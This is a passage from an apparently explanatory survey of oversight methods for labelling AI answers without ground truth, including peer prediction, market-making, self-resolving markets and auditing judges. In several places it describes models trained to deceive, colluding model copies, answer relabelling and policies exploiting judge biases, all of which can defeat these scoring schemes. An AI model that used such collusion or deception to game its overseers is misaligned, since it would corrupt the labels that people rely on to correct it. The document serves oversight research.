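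Traders can also manipulate the verdict instead of the price. *Evidence Markets* (2026) studies markets that settle on evidence supplied by the traders, who can influence the verdict by withholding some of it. The paper limits how much a trader can gain from withholding in proportion to the trader's share of all the evidence. This limit gives little protection if one trader holds most of the evidence, as a model's developer often would.

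### Predicting what a person would conclude

*AI safety via market making* (Hubinger, 2020) proposes a market-like way to train a model when no later check will come. One model, the market maker, predicts what a person will believe about a question after hearing the relevant arguments. A second model, the trader, writes an argument meant to move the person's belief as far as possible from that prediction. The market maker then predicts again, and they repeat this until the prediction stops changing. Training rewards the market maker for matching the person's final belief and the trader for how far each argument moves the prediction.

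Suppose the market maker first predicts that the person will end up 20% sure that a sorting program is faulty. The trader then presents a list that the program sorts wrongly. The prediction rises to 95%, and no further argument changes it. With enough training, the market maker should predict 95% from the start. The developer then discards the trader and uses the market maker's predictions as labels.

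The trader must aim only to maximize the effect of its current argument. In the example, showing the faulty list immediately earns it 0.75. If it planned ahead, it could first mislead the person to lower the prediction from 20% to 5%, and then show the list, for a total of 0.15 + 0.90 = 1.05. Hubinger considers this short-sightedness easier to enforce than what debate needs, but nobody has shown how to guarantee it.

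A commenter on the proposal argued that it can settle fewer questions than debate. Suppose a person can add only two numbers at a time and wants the sum of 1,024 numbers. In a debate, the opponent can lead the person to a false step in about ten choices, but under the proposal the person would have to see over a thousand additions. Hubinger replied that the trader could cite the market maker's own predictions for smaller sums. The commenter objected that such arguments could be circular. The trader could defend "8 − 5 = 2" by citing a prediction that 2 + 5 = 8, and defend that prediction by citing the first claim. The predictions might also never stabilize if there is always another argument that changes the person's mind.

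Even if the method works as intended, its label is only what the person would conclude. If a false argument is more convincing than the true one, the market maker will learn to predict the false conclusion.

Gho, Muppavarapu and colleagues (2025), in *From Competition to Coordination*, tried a simplified version with no person and no training. The same model played both roles for up to ten rounds, and they compared its final judgement with its first on five tests of facts, common sense and ethics. Qwen3 8B gained 11 to 18 percentage points on each test, but the stronger gpt-oss-120b got slightly worse on four of the five. Some of the gains may come simply from giving the model more chances to think. They also assumed that the model would act in good faith in both roles, so the results don't show how the market maker would do against a trader trained to mislead it.

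## Scoring answers against other answers when no outcome will come

Prediction markets need somebody to check at least a few of the answers. Some questions have answers that nobody can check, such as what would have happened under a policy that a government rejected. For these questions, the overseer can only compare answers with one another.

The simplest scheme pays people for giving the same answer as somebody else. In a picture-labelling example from Lehmann (2025), *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, someone who recognizes an Iberian lynx, but doubts that others will, can expect to earn more by writing just "lynx". Like majority voting, the scheme favours the most common answer over the best-informed one.

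Peer prediction instead rewards an answer for helping somebody predict other answers. The source gives the answer that receives the score, and the target separately answers the same question. An expert predicts the target's answer twice, before and after seeing the source's. The source's score is

score = log Pr(target's answer given source's answer) − log Pr(target's answer)

Suppose two models, a source and a target, judge whether a program is faulty, and an expert predicts the target's answer. The expert gives a 50% chance that the target will say "faulty", then raises it to 80% after seeing that the source said "faulty". If the target does say "faulty", the source scores ln(0.8/0.5) = 0.47. If not, it scores ln(0.2/0.5) = −0.92. If the expert's 80% is accurate, the source scores 0.19 on average. A source that answered by coin toss while the expert still trusted it would score −0.22 on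 average.

The method relies on the data-processing inequality. Rewriting an answer cannot increase the information it shares with another answer, unless the rewriter knows something more about that other answer. Padding and confident language should therefore not raise an answer's score. In *Scoring Rules! Statistical and Strategic Alignment for Text Evaluation Metrics* (2026), Xu, Lu and colleagues tested this on peer reviews, summaries and answers to questions. Language-model judges agreed most closely with human ratings but were easy to manipulate, while scores based on shared information were much harder to inflate.

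### A small expert and much larger models

*Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (Qiu, Carroll and Allen, 2026) applies peer prediction to language models. An expert reads three earlier questions with answers by "Alice" and "Bob", then a new question with Alice's answer. A program calculates the probability the expert gives to Bob's actual answer, word for word, first with Alice's answers and then without them. The method works on whole written answers, so nobody has to decide whether two answers match.

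The training data came from having several models answer each question. The highest-scoring answer became the preferred one in a pair for direct preference optimization, and the lowest-scoring became the rejected one. This method rejects an answer even when all of them are right. If each of four answers independently had a 30% chance of being wrong, all four would be right on 24% of questions, so at least 24% of the rejected answers would be right.

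In the main experiment, the researchers first trained Llama-3.1-8B on 50,000 deceptive answers, which lowered its accuracy. They then trained it on 120,000 pairs of answers chosen by peer prediction. The answers came from four copies of Llama-3.1-8B, one of which was told to deceive. The only expert was SmolLM-135M, which is about a sixtieth of Llama's size. Training on these pairs recovered most of the lost accuracy and worked better than training on direct ratings from either SmolLM-135M or Mistral-7B.

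The model knew many of the answers before it learned to deceive, and the same training had little effect on uncorrupted models. The experiment therefore shows that these labels can undo deception, but it does not show that they can teach a model to answer questions it would otherwise get wrong.

Qiu and colleagues also compared how well peer prediction and direct judging distinguished honest answers from deceptive ones. Direct judging was worse than random guessing when the deceptive model was 5 to 20 times the judge's size. Peer prediction got better as the gap widened, and still worked when the answering models were more than 100 times larger than the expert. Qiu and colleagues suggest that a weak expert depends more on the source because it cannot work out the answer itself, so a misleading source does more harm. The trend also held for the question-answering model from the study by Wen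 and colleagues, which nobody had told to mislead.

The pattern has exceptions. When one copy of Qwen2.5-7B answered honestly and another deceptively, the honest answer scored higher on 80.3% of questions with a 0.5-billion-parameter expert and on 74.1% with a 7-billion-parameter one. With a 3-billion-parameter expert, it scored higher on only 44.3%, so flagging the lower-scoring answer would have been less accurate than tossing a coin. Qiu and colleagues recommend trying several experts on questions with known answers and keeping the best.

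An honest answer can also be wrong. The table shows the correlation between an answer's score and whether it was correct.

| Parameters of expert or judge | Peer prediction | Direct judging |
|---|---|---|
| 135 million | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| 360 million | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| 0.5 billion | 0.19 | −0.02 |
| 1 billion | 0.05 | 0.12 |
| 3 billion | −0.04 | 0.19 |
| 7 billion | −0.16 | 0.24 |

These correlations are low even for ones between a continuous score and a yes-or-no fact. For comparison, the labeller's Matthews correlation coefficient was 0.69 in the earlier batch of 1,000 answers. Peer prediction was the better method only with the smallest models, and it favoured wrong answers with the largest expert.

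Scores averaged over a whole subject look more reliable in mathematics, where the correlation between mean score and mean accuracy was 0.80. The correlation was only 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge. The scores are therefore more useful for comparing models on technical subjects than for flagging single answers. They also take more computing than direct judging, with about 37,000 questions requiring 20–80 GPU hours instead of 10–30.

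### What the theorem assumes

Qiu and colleagues prove that honesty is an equilibrium, meaning that no participant or expert can expect to gain by reporting dishonestly if everyone else reports honestly. No other equilibrium gives any of them a higher average reward. The theorem assumes that all participants and experts start with the same beliefs about how likely each combination of answers is (a shared prior).

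Models trained on different data will not have exactly the same prior. A second theorem allows the priors to differ if they all come from the same population and the numbers of participants and experts are both at least

16(I₀ + L₀)/ε × log((I₀ + L₀)/ε + |A|/δ)

I₀ limits how strongly one participant's answer can predict another's, and L₀ limits how far priors can differ. |A| is the number of possible answers, ε is the most anyone can expect to gain by being dishonest, and δ is the chance that the guarantee fails. If |A| = 4, I₀ + L₀ = 2, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the formula requires about 1,470 participants and as many experts. The main experiment had four participants and one expert. Smaller groups may work in practice, but the theorem does not cover them.

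In both theorems, "honest" means that a participant reports what it believes. If the belief is false, the honest answer is wrong.

### Shared mistakes and lone dissenters

Suppose ten models answer a yes-or-no question. Nine rely on the same outdated fact and say "yes", and the tenth correctly says "no". These models have often agreed before, so seeing one model's answer raises the expert's forecast that the next will match it from 50% to 80%. A model that says "yes" scores 0.47 against each of the eight peers that agree with it and −0.92 against the dissenter, averaging 0.32. The dissenter scores −0.92 against every peer. The training pair would then have a wrong answer as the preferred one and the only right answer as the rejected one.

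Using models from different developers may not prevent correlated errors. *A Jury, Not an Electorate* (2026) compared 36 pairs of models. Pairs with the same pre-training lineage agreed on errors 42.0% of the time, and pairs with different lineages 43.9%, both more than 10 points above chance. In the market experiment by Begin and colleagues, however, mixing model families did reduce correlated errors.

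Deception can score higher than honesty in the same way if enough participants are deceptive. With Mistral-7B as the expert and four copies of Llama-3.1-8B as participants, the scores penalised a single deceptive copy but favoured deception when two or more were deceptive. With the much smaller SmolLM-360M, the scores still favoured honesty when two copies were deceptive, but results were mixed with three.

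Participants could also all give the same answer to every question. The expert would then predict that answer without help, so everyone would score zero. This strategy earns a lower score than honesty, but it can be stable, because one participant that starts answering honestly still cannot help the expert predict peers that always say the same thing.

If every model says "right" when it believes "wrong" and vice versa, their answers predict each other as well as honest answers would, so their scores don't drop. *Incentivizing Truthful Language Models via Peer Elicitation Games* (2025) proposes a different score based on shared information and proves that honesty maximizes it when the peer is honest, but consistently relabelling the answers gives the same score.

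Copies of one model could collude without communicating, because they tend to respond to a question in the same way. They might all choose the same odd example, which would help the expert predict their wording but reveal nothing about the truth. The theorems by Qiu and colleagues rule out gains only for a participant that deviates alone, and they leave collusion as an open problem. *Let's Measure Information Step-by-Step* (2025), which scores answers by the information they share, recommends using such scores alongside the judgement of subject-matter experts rather than as a standalone ranking.

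### Rewarding answers that are surprisingly common

The Bayesian truth serum, which Prelec introduced in 2004, gives minority answers a better chance of scoring well. Each respondent gives an answer and predicts what share of respondents will give each answer. One part of the score is the logarithm of the ratio of the answer's actual share to its predicted share, and the other part rewards accurate predictions.

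Suppose everyone predicts that 25% will answer "false", but 40% do. Each "false" answer then scores ln(0.40/0.25) = 0.47, and each "true" answer scores ln(0.60/0.75) = −0.22. The minority answer scores higher because it is more common than people predicted.

*Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy, 2026) used this score as the reward in GRPO to stop a model from changing its answers to agree with the user. The model's several attempts at each question served as the respondents. On true-or-false questions, the share of answers that flipped under pressure fell from 23% to 4%, and accuracy under pressure rose from 80% to 93%. The default score worked about as well as a reward based on the correct answers.

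Part of the explanation may be that the method gives rarer answers higher scores. Another scoring rule that does this, but doesn't require predictions, had the same effect. Mytsyk and colleagues also point out that the method elicits the model's own belief, which may be wrong. It is a promising way to correct a model that hides what it believes, but it can't correct a false belief.

The lone dissenter's score depends on what share of the ten everyone predicted would say "no". The actual share is 10%, so the dissenter would score 0.69 if everyone expected 5% and −0.69 if everyone expected 20%, though its answer would be just as correct in either case.

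### Markets that settle on a later forecast

*Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes* combines forecasts as well as scoring them. Traders arrive one at a time, see all earlier forecasts, add their own and leave. After each forecast, the market closes with a fixed probability. The last trader's forecast, r, then takes the place of the outcome. An earlier trader who moved the forecast from q₀ to q receives

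payment = r × ln(q/q₀) + (1 − r) × ln((1 − q)/(1 − q₀))

Suppose a trader raises the probability that an answer is wrong from 0.5 to 0.8. If the final forecast is 0.9, the trader earns 0.33. If it is 0.3, the trader loses 0.50.

The last trader's forecast is a reasonable substitute for the truth because that trader has seen the most information. But the last trader has also seen the earlier forecasts, so an earlier trader has a reason to exaggerate in order to shift the last one. This influence fades if enough people with their own information trade in between. The final few traders receive a flat fee because too few people trade after them for their influence to fade.

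The paper's bound gives the number of later traders needed. If each trader has a private clue that is right 80% of the time, 21 later traders guarantee that the final forecast a trader expects is within one percentage point of the trader's own belief. With clues that are right 70% of the time, the number is 45. A market that scores 20 traders on average and pays the last 21 a flat fee would have a 1/41 probability of closing after each forecast.

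The proof that honest forecasting is an equilibrium assumes that forecasters share a prior and that their clues are independent once the truth is fixed. Copies of one model don't meet the second assumption because they tend to make the same mistakes.

Sceptics object that nothing outside such a market checks its forecasts. *Evidence Markets* describes the beliefs that settle it as self-referential. If all the traders share a misconception, the last one will confirm it and everyone who moved the forecast towards it will profit. *Carroll Mechanisms* adds that the last trader is extremely powerful, and that it would be hard to open the market to everyone. For example, somebody with many accounts could trade early under one name and hope to be last under another. An overseer could provide an outside check by reserving the final places for trusted forecasters, but the label would then depend on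 their judgement.

The paper leaves empirical tests to future work. The closest evidence Lehmann reviews is a 2021 study by Karger and colleagues, in which 1,284 people worked on ten forecasting tasks. Some learned that they would earn the most by predicting the forecasts of people with proven records. This group was significantly more accurate than people who received no reward for accuracy. The result is encouraging, but the proven forecasters had built their records on questions with known outcomes.

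Lehmann reviewed more than 25 mechanisms for getting honest answers without ground truth and does not yet recommend any for practical use. The evidence is sparse and weak, mainly because people struggle to understand how the payments work. That difficulty may matter less for a policy, which can learn what earns reward without understanding the rule. Lehmann also advises scoring against the truth whenever possible, even if the chance of a check is small. An overseer who can check a few randomly chosen answers should therefore run an ordinary market.

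### Asking traders for evidence

*Evidence Markets* tries to supply an anchor by paying traders for evidence as well as forecasts. Suppose traders are forecasting which of two models is better at a task. They submit test questions with answers, and the market closes once it has a set number of questions. A lottery then picks the winner, favouring the model with more correct answers.

The lottery limits what a trader can gain by withholding evidence, but it makes the verdict unreliable. Suppose one trader holds 10% of the evidence, and the designer wants to guarantee that withholding it shifts the odds by no more than five percentage points. Under the paper's bound, a model that got 90% of the questions right would then win only about 60% of the time against one that got 50% right. An overseer would do better to ignore the lottery and base the label on the collected evidence.

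Somebody still has to decide which evidence is valid. The designers reject peer prediction for this task because the people checking the evidence might also have money on the result. They use a language-model judge instead and let traders stake money to dispute its decisions, but concede that the judge remains a central point of failure. The resulting label can therefore be wrong in the same ways as any other judge's.

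*Extrapolating Volition with Recursive Information Markets* (Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh, 2026) describes a market where a buyer can purchase further information about the information on offer. In the paper's example, a persuasive claim raises the buyer's probability for an event from 10% to 40%, but the buyer would raise it only to 20% if given context that the claim omits. A seller who is paid for the claim's immediate effect leaves that context out. In a recursive market, another seller can profit by supplying it before the buyer decides.

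One proposed training method has copies of a model take turns adding information until none expects to gain by adding more. A person then rewards each contribution based on everything that followed. This extends Hubinger's market-making proposal beyond yes-or-no questions. A working server for the market has been built, but the training method has not been tested.

The training method can also suppress a correct answer. This can happen when a true claim has a misleading rebuttal that is easy to make, and answering the rebuttal would lose more reward than it gains. The first copy would probably lose the exchange, so it never makes the claim.

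## Testing and combining the sources before training on them

Judges, votes and peer scores all produce labels with unknown error rates. An overseer can audit a source in four steps before training a policy on its labels.

1. Try it on similar tasks with known answers, and hide the answers from it.
2. Plant errors in good answers and count how many it flags.
3. Have experts check a random sample of its labels on the real task.
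4. Train a policy against it, then repeat the first three steps on the trained policy's answers.

### Hidden answers

Zhou exposed the judge's inflated pass rate with an audit of this kind.

*RTLReviewBench* (Mahmud, 2026) tested 12 language models as reviewers of hardware designs written in code. The test uses 114 pairs of designs, each pair written to the same specification, with a bug in one of the two. The reviewer sees the specification and one design, and decides whether the design is correct. The correct answers come from simulations and are hidden from the reviewer.

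Eleven of the 12 models missed at most 3.5% of the bugs, but they also flagged between 2% and 59% of the correct designs. With the same error rates on the standard batch of 1,000 answers, 300 of them wrong, GPT-4.1 would produce 295 correct flags and 411 false alarms, while Claude Haiku 5.5 would produce 289 correct flags and 12 false alarms. Most of the judges in other studies made the opposite mistake and passed too many wrong answers, so an overseer has to measure both error rates for each new kind of task.

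The test questions should also be as hard as the real ones. Gupta and Joshi cite a judge that flagged 0.6% of right answers as wrong on the easiest quarter of problems and 49.0% on the hardest quarter. An average over all the problems would hide this difference.

Some of a source's apparent errors are errors in the answer key. Mahmud found six designs labeled "buggy" that worked correctly and had failed their tests only because of quirks in the simulation. These six made up half of the bugs the reviewers seemed to have missed. An overseer should check cases where the source and the key disagree before concluding that the source is wrong.

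If the source includes a critic, the same questions can show whether the critic recognizes wrong answers better than the judge does. In the experiments by Elasky and colleagues, the critic was better at this whenever debate helped.

### Planted errors

An overseer can plant an error by changing a correct answer, for example by reversing a comparison in a program or deleting a condition from a proof. The source should flag the changed version and pass the original, so each pair tests for both missed errors and false alarms. Someone has to confirm that the change makes the answer wrong, because some changes leave it correct.

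Planted errors can be easier to spot than natural ones. For 42 of the designs, Mahmud had both a real bug written by a language model and a planted one. The 12 reviewers missed the real bug in 28 of 504 reviews and the planted bug in 9 of 504. This may be because a planted bug changes a single visible symbol, while a real one sits in code that a model generated to look right. A catch rate measured on planted errors is therefore likely to be too high.

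*Critical or Compliant?* (2025) reports that people and models both found missing premises harder to detect than inconsistencies or fabrications. Telling a model to look for omissions improved detection but also caused more false alarms. An overseer who tests a source by planting only false statements will not discover this weakness.

Planted errors also provide training examples that take little effort to make, since each one comes with a "this is wrong" label that is certain to be correct and a matching right answer. But a model may learn to recognize only the planted kind. In *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025) trained three small models on worked solutions to multiplication problems and small Sudoku puzzles. They inserted wrong steps into a fifth of the solutions, following each with a statement that it was a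 mistake and then the right step.

On Sudoku, the trained Qwen2.5 model recognized 94% of planted errors but only 8% of natural ones, which came from a version of the model trained on correct solutions. On multiplication, Gemma 3 recognized 83% of planted errors and 20% of natural ones. At least 95% of the natural multiplication errors that Wu and colleagues sampled had an exact match among 10,000 planted ones, so the planted errors were of the right types. Wu and colleagues conclude that the models failed to learn the circumstances in which natural errors occur. The models had only 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, and larger ones may do better. A developer should still use some of the policy's own mistakes as negative examples.

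### Right verdicts for the wrong reason

As in Arcadia Alignment's debate example, a judge can correctly flag a wrong answer because of a flaw that does not exist.

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *FindTheFlaws*, provide five sets of long solutions in which experts have marked or described the errors. They scored models on deciding whether a solution is correct and on identifying the same error as the expert. The table shows the best result by any model on each task. F1 measures how well a model recognizes correct solutions.

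| Set | Subject | Items | Verdict (F1) | Flaws identified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial MedQA | Medicine | 222 | 0.94 | 80% |
| GPQA Diamond Plus | Science | 382 | 0.80 | 69% |
| Modified TheoremQA | Mathematics | 190 | 0.87 | 87% |
| Python650 | Arguments about programs | 1,266 | 0.97 | 77% |
| CELS | Law, surgery and Lojban | 372 | 0.90–0.94 | 82–87% |

The two abilities do not always go together. On the science questions, GPT-4o was about as good at verdicts as Claude Opus 4 and o3-mini, but worse at finding the error. The hardest cases were arguments that reached the right verdict on a program through faulty reasoning. The best model found the fault in 40% of these and a human expert in 26%, though the experts often disagreed about what the fault was.

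Recchia and colleagues acknowledge that people or models introduced some of the flaws on purpose. A deceptive model, or one trained in debate, might make different errors. The researchers also used a language model to decide whether two descriptions referred to the same error, which could favour some styles of explanation.

Mahmud's reviewers cited the real defect in 94% of their correct flags. The exception was Llama 3.3 70B, which flagged 74% of the buggy designs but explained the bug correctly in only 41%. An overseer who asks for a reason with every flag and checks a sample of the reasons can find a judge like this before training starts.

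### Comparing assisted non-experts with experts

Sandwiching tests a whole method of oversight on a task where experts can still check the result. Researchers choose a model that is more capable than non-experts at the task but less reliable than experts. The non-experts use the method to try to get good answers from the model without expert help, and the experts then grade the result.

*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun et al., 2022) uses medical advice as an example. People with no medical training, who may not consult clinicians or the medical literature, try to make a model give only sound advice. When they are satisfied, clinicians review the model's advice. If it is poor, the researchers change the method and start again. They hope to find a method that works at the first attempt, because no experts will be able to correct it on questions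 beyond human ability.

In the researchers' first experiment, people answered specialist exam questions, or questions about a long story they had only five minutes to read. The researchers used an answer key in place of experts to judge the answers. People who could chat with an AI assistant were about 10 percentage points more accurate than the assistant alone, and up to 36 points more accurate than they were without it. The results for each task come from only four people, because the researchers excluded one person from each group who had done better alone than the model.

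In their study of confirmation bias, Recchia and colleagues reanalysed these results and found that people who exchanged more than one message with the assistant about an exam question were less likely to answer it correctly. This may be partly because people asked more about harder questions. The finding is also consistent with people answering what they knew and trusting the assistant with the rest, a strategy that stops working when the assistant knows everything they know. A sandwiching test should therefore use questions on which the non-experts have no knowledge of their own to add.

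Researchers still use the design. In *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026), people without software expertise guide a model in writing a requirements document, and an expert who took no part evaluates it.

### How many labels experts should check

Experts checking a sample should not see the source's verdicts, because people tend to go along with a model. For *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) collected judgements from 416 people on 3,957 items, such as possibly unsafe plans by AI agents. On the items that Claude Sonnet got wrong, groups of three unaided people were right 36.7% of the time, while groups who saw three candidate answers from Sonnet were right 20.6% of the time. The drop is large, but the study did not separate the effect of the assistance from other differences between the groups.

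Suppose experts check 100 randomly chosen flags and confirm 77. The 95% Wilson confidence interval for flag precision is then about 68% to 84%. Checking 400 flags would roughly halve the interval's width.

Samples of passed answers must be larger than samples of flagged ones because errors are rarer among passes. In the standard batch, 60 of the 690 passed answers are wrong. If experts check 100 passes and find nine errors, the interval for the error rate is about 5% to 16%. The batch could contain 33 to 112 false passes, so with 240 correct flags, the catch rate could be between 68% and 88%. The overseer has to check about 115 flags to estimate flag precision to within a tenth of its value, but about 4,000 passes to estimate their error rate equally well.

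Estimating how many of the labeller's passes are wrong gets harder as the policy improves. When only 50 of 1,000 answers are wrong, the same labeller passes 865 answers, 10 of them wrong. A sample of 100 passes would contain no errors about 31% of the time. Even if all 100 are right, the true error rate among passes could be as high as 3%. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1%, experts would have to check 299 passes and find no errors.

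Expert mistakes also distort the two samples differently. If experts misjudge 5% of right answers and 5% of wrong ones, they will confirm about 75% of the flags instead of 77%, which hardly matters. But they will report errors in 13% of the passes instead of 9%, because they wrongly reject some of the many right answers. A second expert should therefore review every reported error among the passes.

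### Repeating the audit after training

Training can change a source's error rates, so Gupta and Joshi recommend measuring both error rates on the policy's own answers at the start and end of training. In one study they cite, a weak judge graded medical answers against a list of criteria. Among the criteria the judge newly credited, the share that the answers did not meet rose from 39% to 65% during training. There was no such trend with a strong judge.

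A source's accuracy before training only roughly predicts the result of training on it. In another study, judges that were at most 81% accurate made the policy worse, and those that were at least 92% accurate improved it. But a checker that was far more accurate than a rule-based one on a fixed set of answers improved the trained policy by only 0.8 points.

One trial run may not be enough. Five of ten otherwise similar runs with the same judge collapsed. A short run may also end before the policy starts exploiting a weakness. When researchers gave judges eight different biases, policies began exploiting six of them between training steps 68 and 478, and never exploited the other two.

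If the overseer changes the source after seeing the audit results, the next audit needs new questions. Otherwise the source may pass only because the overseer adjusted it to fit the old questions.

### Combining two labellers

Suppose two labellers each flag 80% of wrong answers and 10% of right ones, and their errors are independent. In the standard batch, either one alone gives 240 correct flags and 70 false alarms. Requiring both to flag an answer gives 192 correct flags and 7 false alarms, which raises precision from 77% to 96%. Accepting a flag from either gives 288 correct flags and 133 false alarms, so precision falls to 68%, but only 12 wrong answers go unflagged. Requiring both flags is better for choosing rejected answers to train on, while accepting either is better for choosing which answers to send to an expert.

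These gains depend on the errors being independent. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the chance that two labellers with error rates e₁ and e₂ make the same mistake:

shared error rate = e₁e₂ + ρ√(e₁(1 − e₁)e₂(1 − e₂))

Here ρ is the correlation between their errors. The table applies the formula separately to missed errors and false alarms. The first two rows each list correct flags, then false alarms.

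| | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.56 | ρ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both must flag | 192 / 7 | 219 / 42 | 240 / 70 |
| Either may flag | 288 / 133 | 261 / 98 | 240 / 70 |
| Wrong answers that both pass | 12 | 39 | 60 |

When the errors coincide completely, the second labeller adds nothing.

### How correlated the errors of current models are

The middle column uses a value measured in *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026), where GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 chose the better of two responses. Each was right 91–93% of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, and they made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. For forecasts, *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average error correlation of 0.77 between models from three companies, which is a problem for markets whose traders are models.

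*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found, across large collections of models, that more accurate models tend to share more of their errors. In one extreme case, two models from different companies, with no publicly stated connection, gave the same wrong answer to 99.87% of the questions both got wrong.

Agreement among models is weaker evidence than it looks, because models often make the same mistakes. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, unanimous verdicts by nine models were right 90.9% of the time, whereas independent judges of the same quality would have been right 99.99% of the time. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a multiple-choice question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%.

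Panels of judges sometimes help even when their members' errors are correlated. *SynthAVE* (2026) used 21 combinations of model and prompt as judges to check product descriptions. Error correlations averaged 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 between families, so the 21 judges were equivalent to only about 2.6 independent votes. The panel still beat every individual judge.

Choosing a second labeller from another family may gain little if that labeller makes more errors. Gorbett and colleagues tested pairs of models on true and false claims, using a simple classifier to read each model's verdict from its internal activity. Pairs from different families had an error correlation of 0.26, compared with 0.36 within families, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type of classifier, that share rose slightly. The formula explains why. If two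 labellers each miss 20% of errors, with a correlation of 0.36, both miss 9.8% of the errors. Replacing one with a labeller that misses 25% but has a correlation of only 0.26 with the other lowers that share only to 9.5%.

More varied combinations of sources look better. Hossain and colleagues found a correlation of 0.07 between leading models and small open ones. Adding five small models to six leading ones raised the effective number of independent judges from 1.9 to 3.8, but a vote among the three strongest models was more accurate than a vote among all 11. Shi and colleagues found a correlation of 0.41 between people's errors and a model's, compared with 0.60 between two models' errors.

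Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of trusted labels to measure the mistakes the judges share and choose a voting rule. When they tried this on eight sets of factual claims, with 100 trusted labels each, the procedure chose a plain majority vote every time. The trusted labels are still useful for checking whether one judge would do better than the vote.

An overseer with no trusted labels can find some errors that two labellers share by checking their consistency on pairs of opposite claims, such as "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72". In an example by Gorbett and colleagues, both labellers accept the false claim in 10 of 100 pairs, and in 6 of those 10 they also accept the true one. The overseer can count these 6 without knowing any answers, because accepting both claims is a contradiction. In the other 4, both labellers accept only the false claim, and the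 overseer cannot tell this from agreement on the true one.

### Leaving answers unlabelled

Two labellers can also abstain when they disagree. If their errors are independent, they agree on 778 of the 1,000 answers in the standard batch, and only 19 of those labels (2.4%) are wrong. A single labeller labelling all 1,000 gets 130 wrong. Of the other 222 answers, 96 are wrong, so giving them all the same label would mislabel at least 43% of them. If the labellers' errors have a correlation of 0.56, they agree on 902 answers and about 81 of those labels (9%) are wrong, so correlated errors make abstention less useful too.

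An overseer could hand the uncertain answers to people. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), people checked facts more accurately than an AI rater when the AI's confidence was low, and splitting the work by confidence beat using either alone. Shi and colleagues had less success using confidence to choose between the unaided groups' answers and Sonnet's. Perfect choices would have raised accuracy from 65.3% to 78.0%, but across 260 set-ups, even the best rule for each, picked with hindsight, averaged 0.3 points below the better of the two sources. Confidence can guide abstention only if it distinguishes right answers from wrong ones, which the overseer can test on the hidden answers.

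Training has to leave out any attempt on which the overseer abstains. Suppose the overseer passes five of eight attempts at a question, flags one and abstains on two. Giving those two a reward of 0.5, halfway between a flag and a pass, would penalize them because the group's average reward is then 0.75. Under GRPO, each would get an advantage of −0.71, and training would push the policy away from both. If the overseer drops them and calculates the advantages from the other six, they have no direct effect on the policy.

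Dropping undecided answers is also risky because the policy can avoid penalties by writing answers that nobody can judge. The overseer should track the share of answers left unlabelled during training and report it with the flag precision. Mahmud allowed reviewers to abstain but counted abstentions as wrong. This is reasonable for ranking reviewers, but it would make a cautious source look no better than a careless one.

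### What no audit can show

An audit can only test a source on questions that somebody can answer, so it cannot show that the results carry over to questions nobody can check.

The results may not even carry over between sets of questions with known answers. Gorbett and colleagues trained a detector to find false claims that two models had both accepted. Given one such false claim and one true claim, it ranked the false one as more suspicious 82% of the time on the kinds of claims it had trained on, but only 64–66% of the time on new kinds. Guessing would give 50%. Elasky and colleagues call it a hypothesis that their debate results will carry over to questions without checkable answers.

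Expert checks on the real task do not remove the problem, because experts will confirm any mistake they share with the source. An overseer can group test questions by difficulty and see whether error rates rise with it. A rise is a reason not to use the source on harder questions. If the rates stay level, using the source on questions beyond human ability still means assuming that the rates stay level there too.
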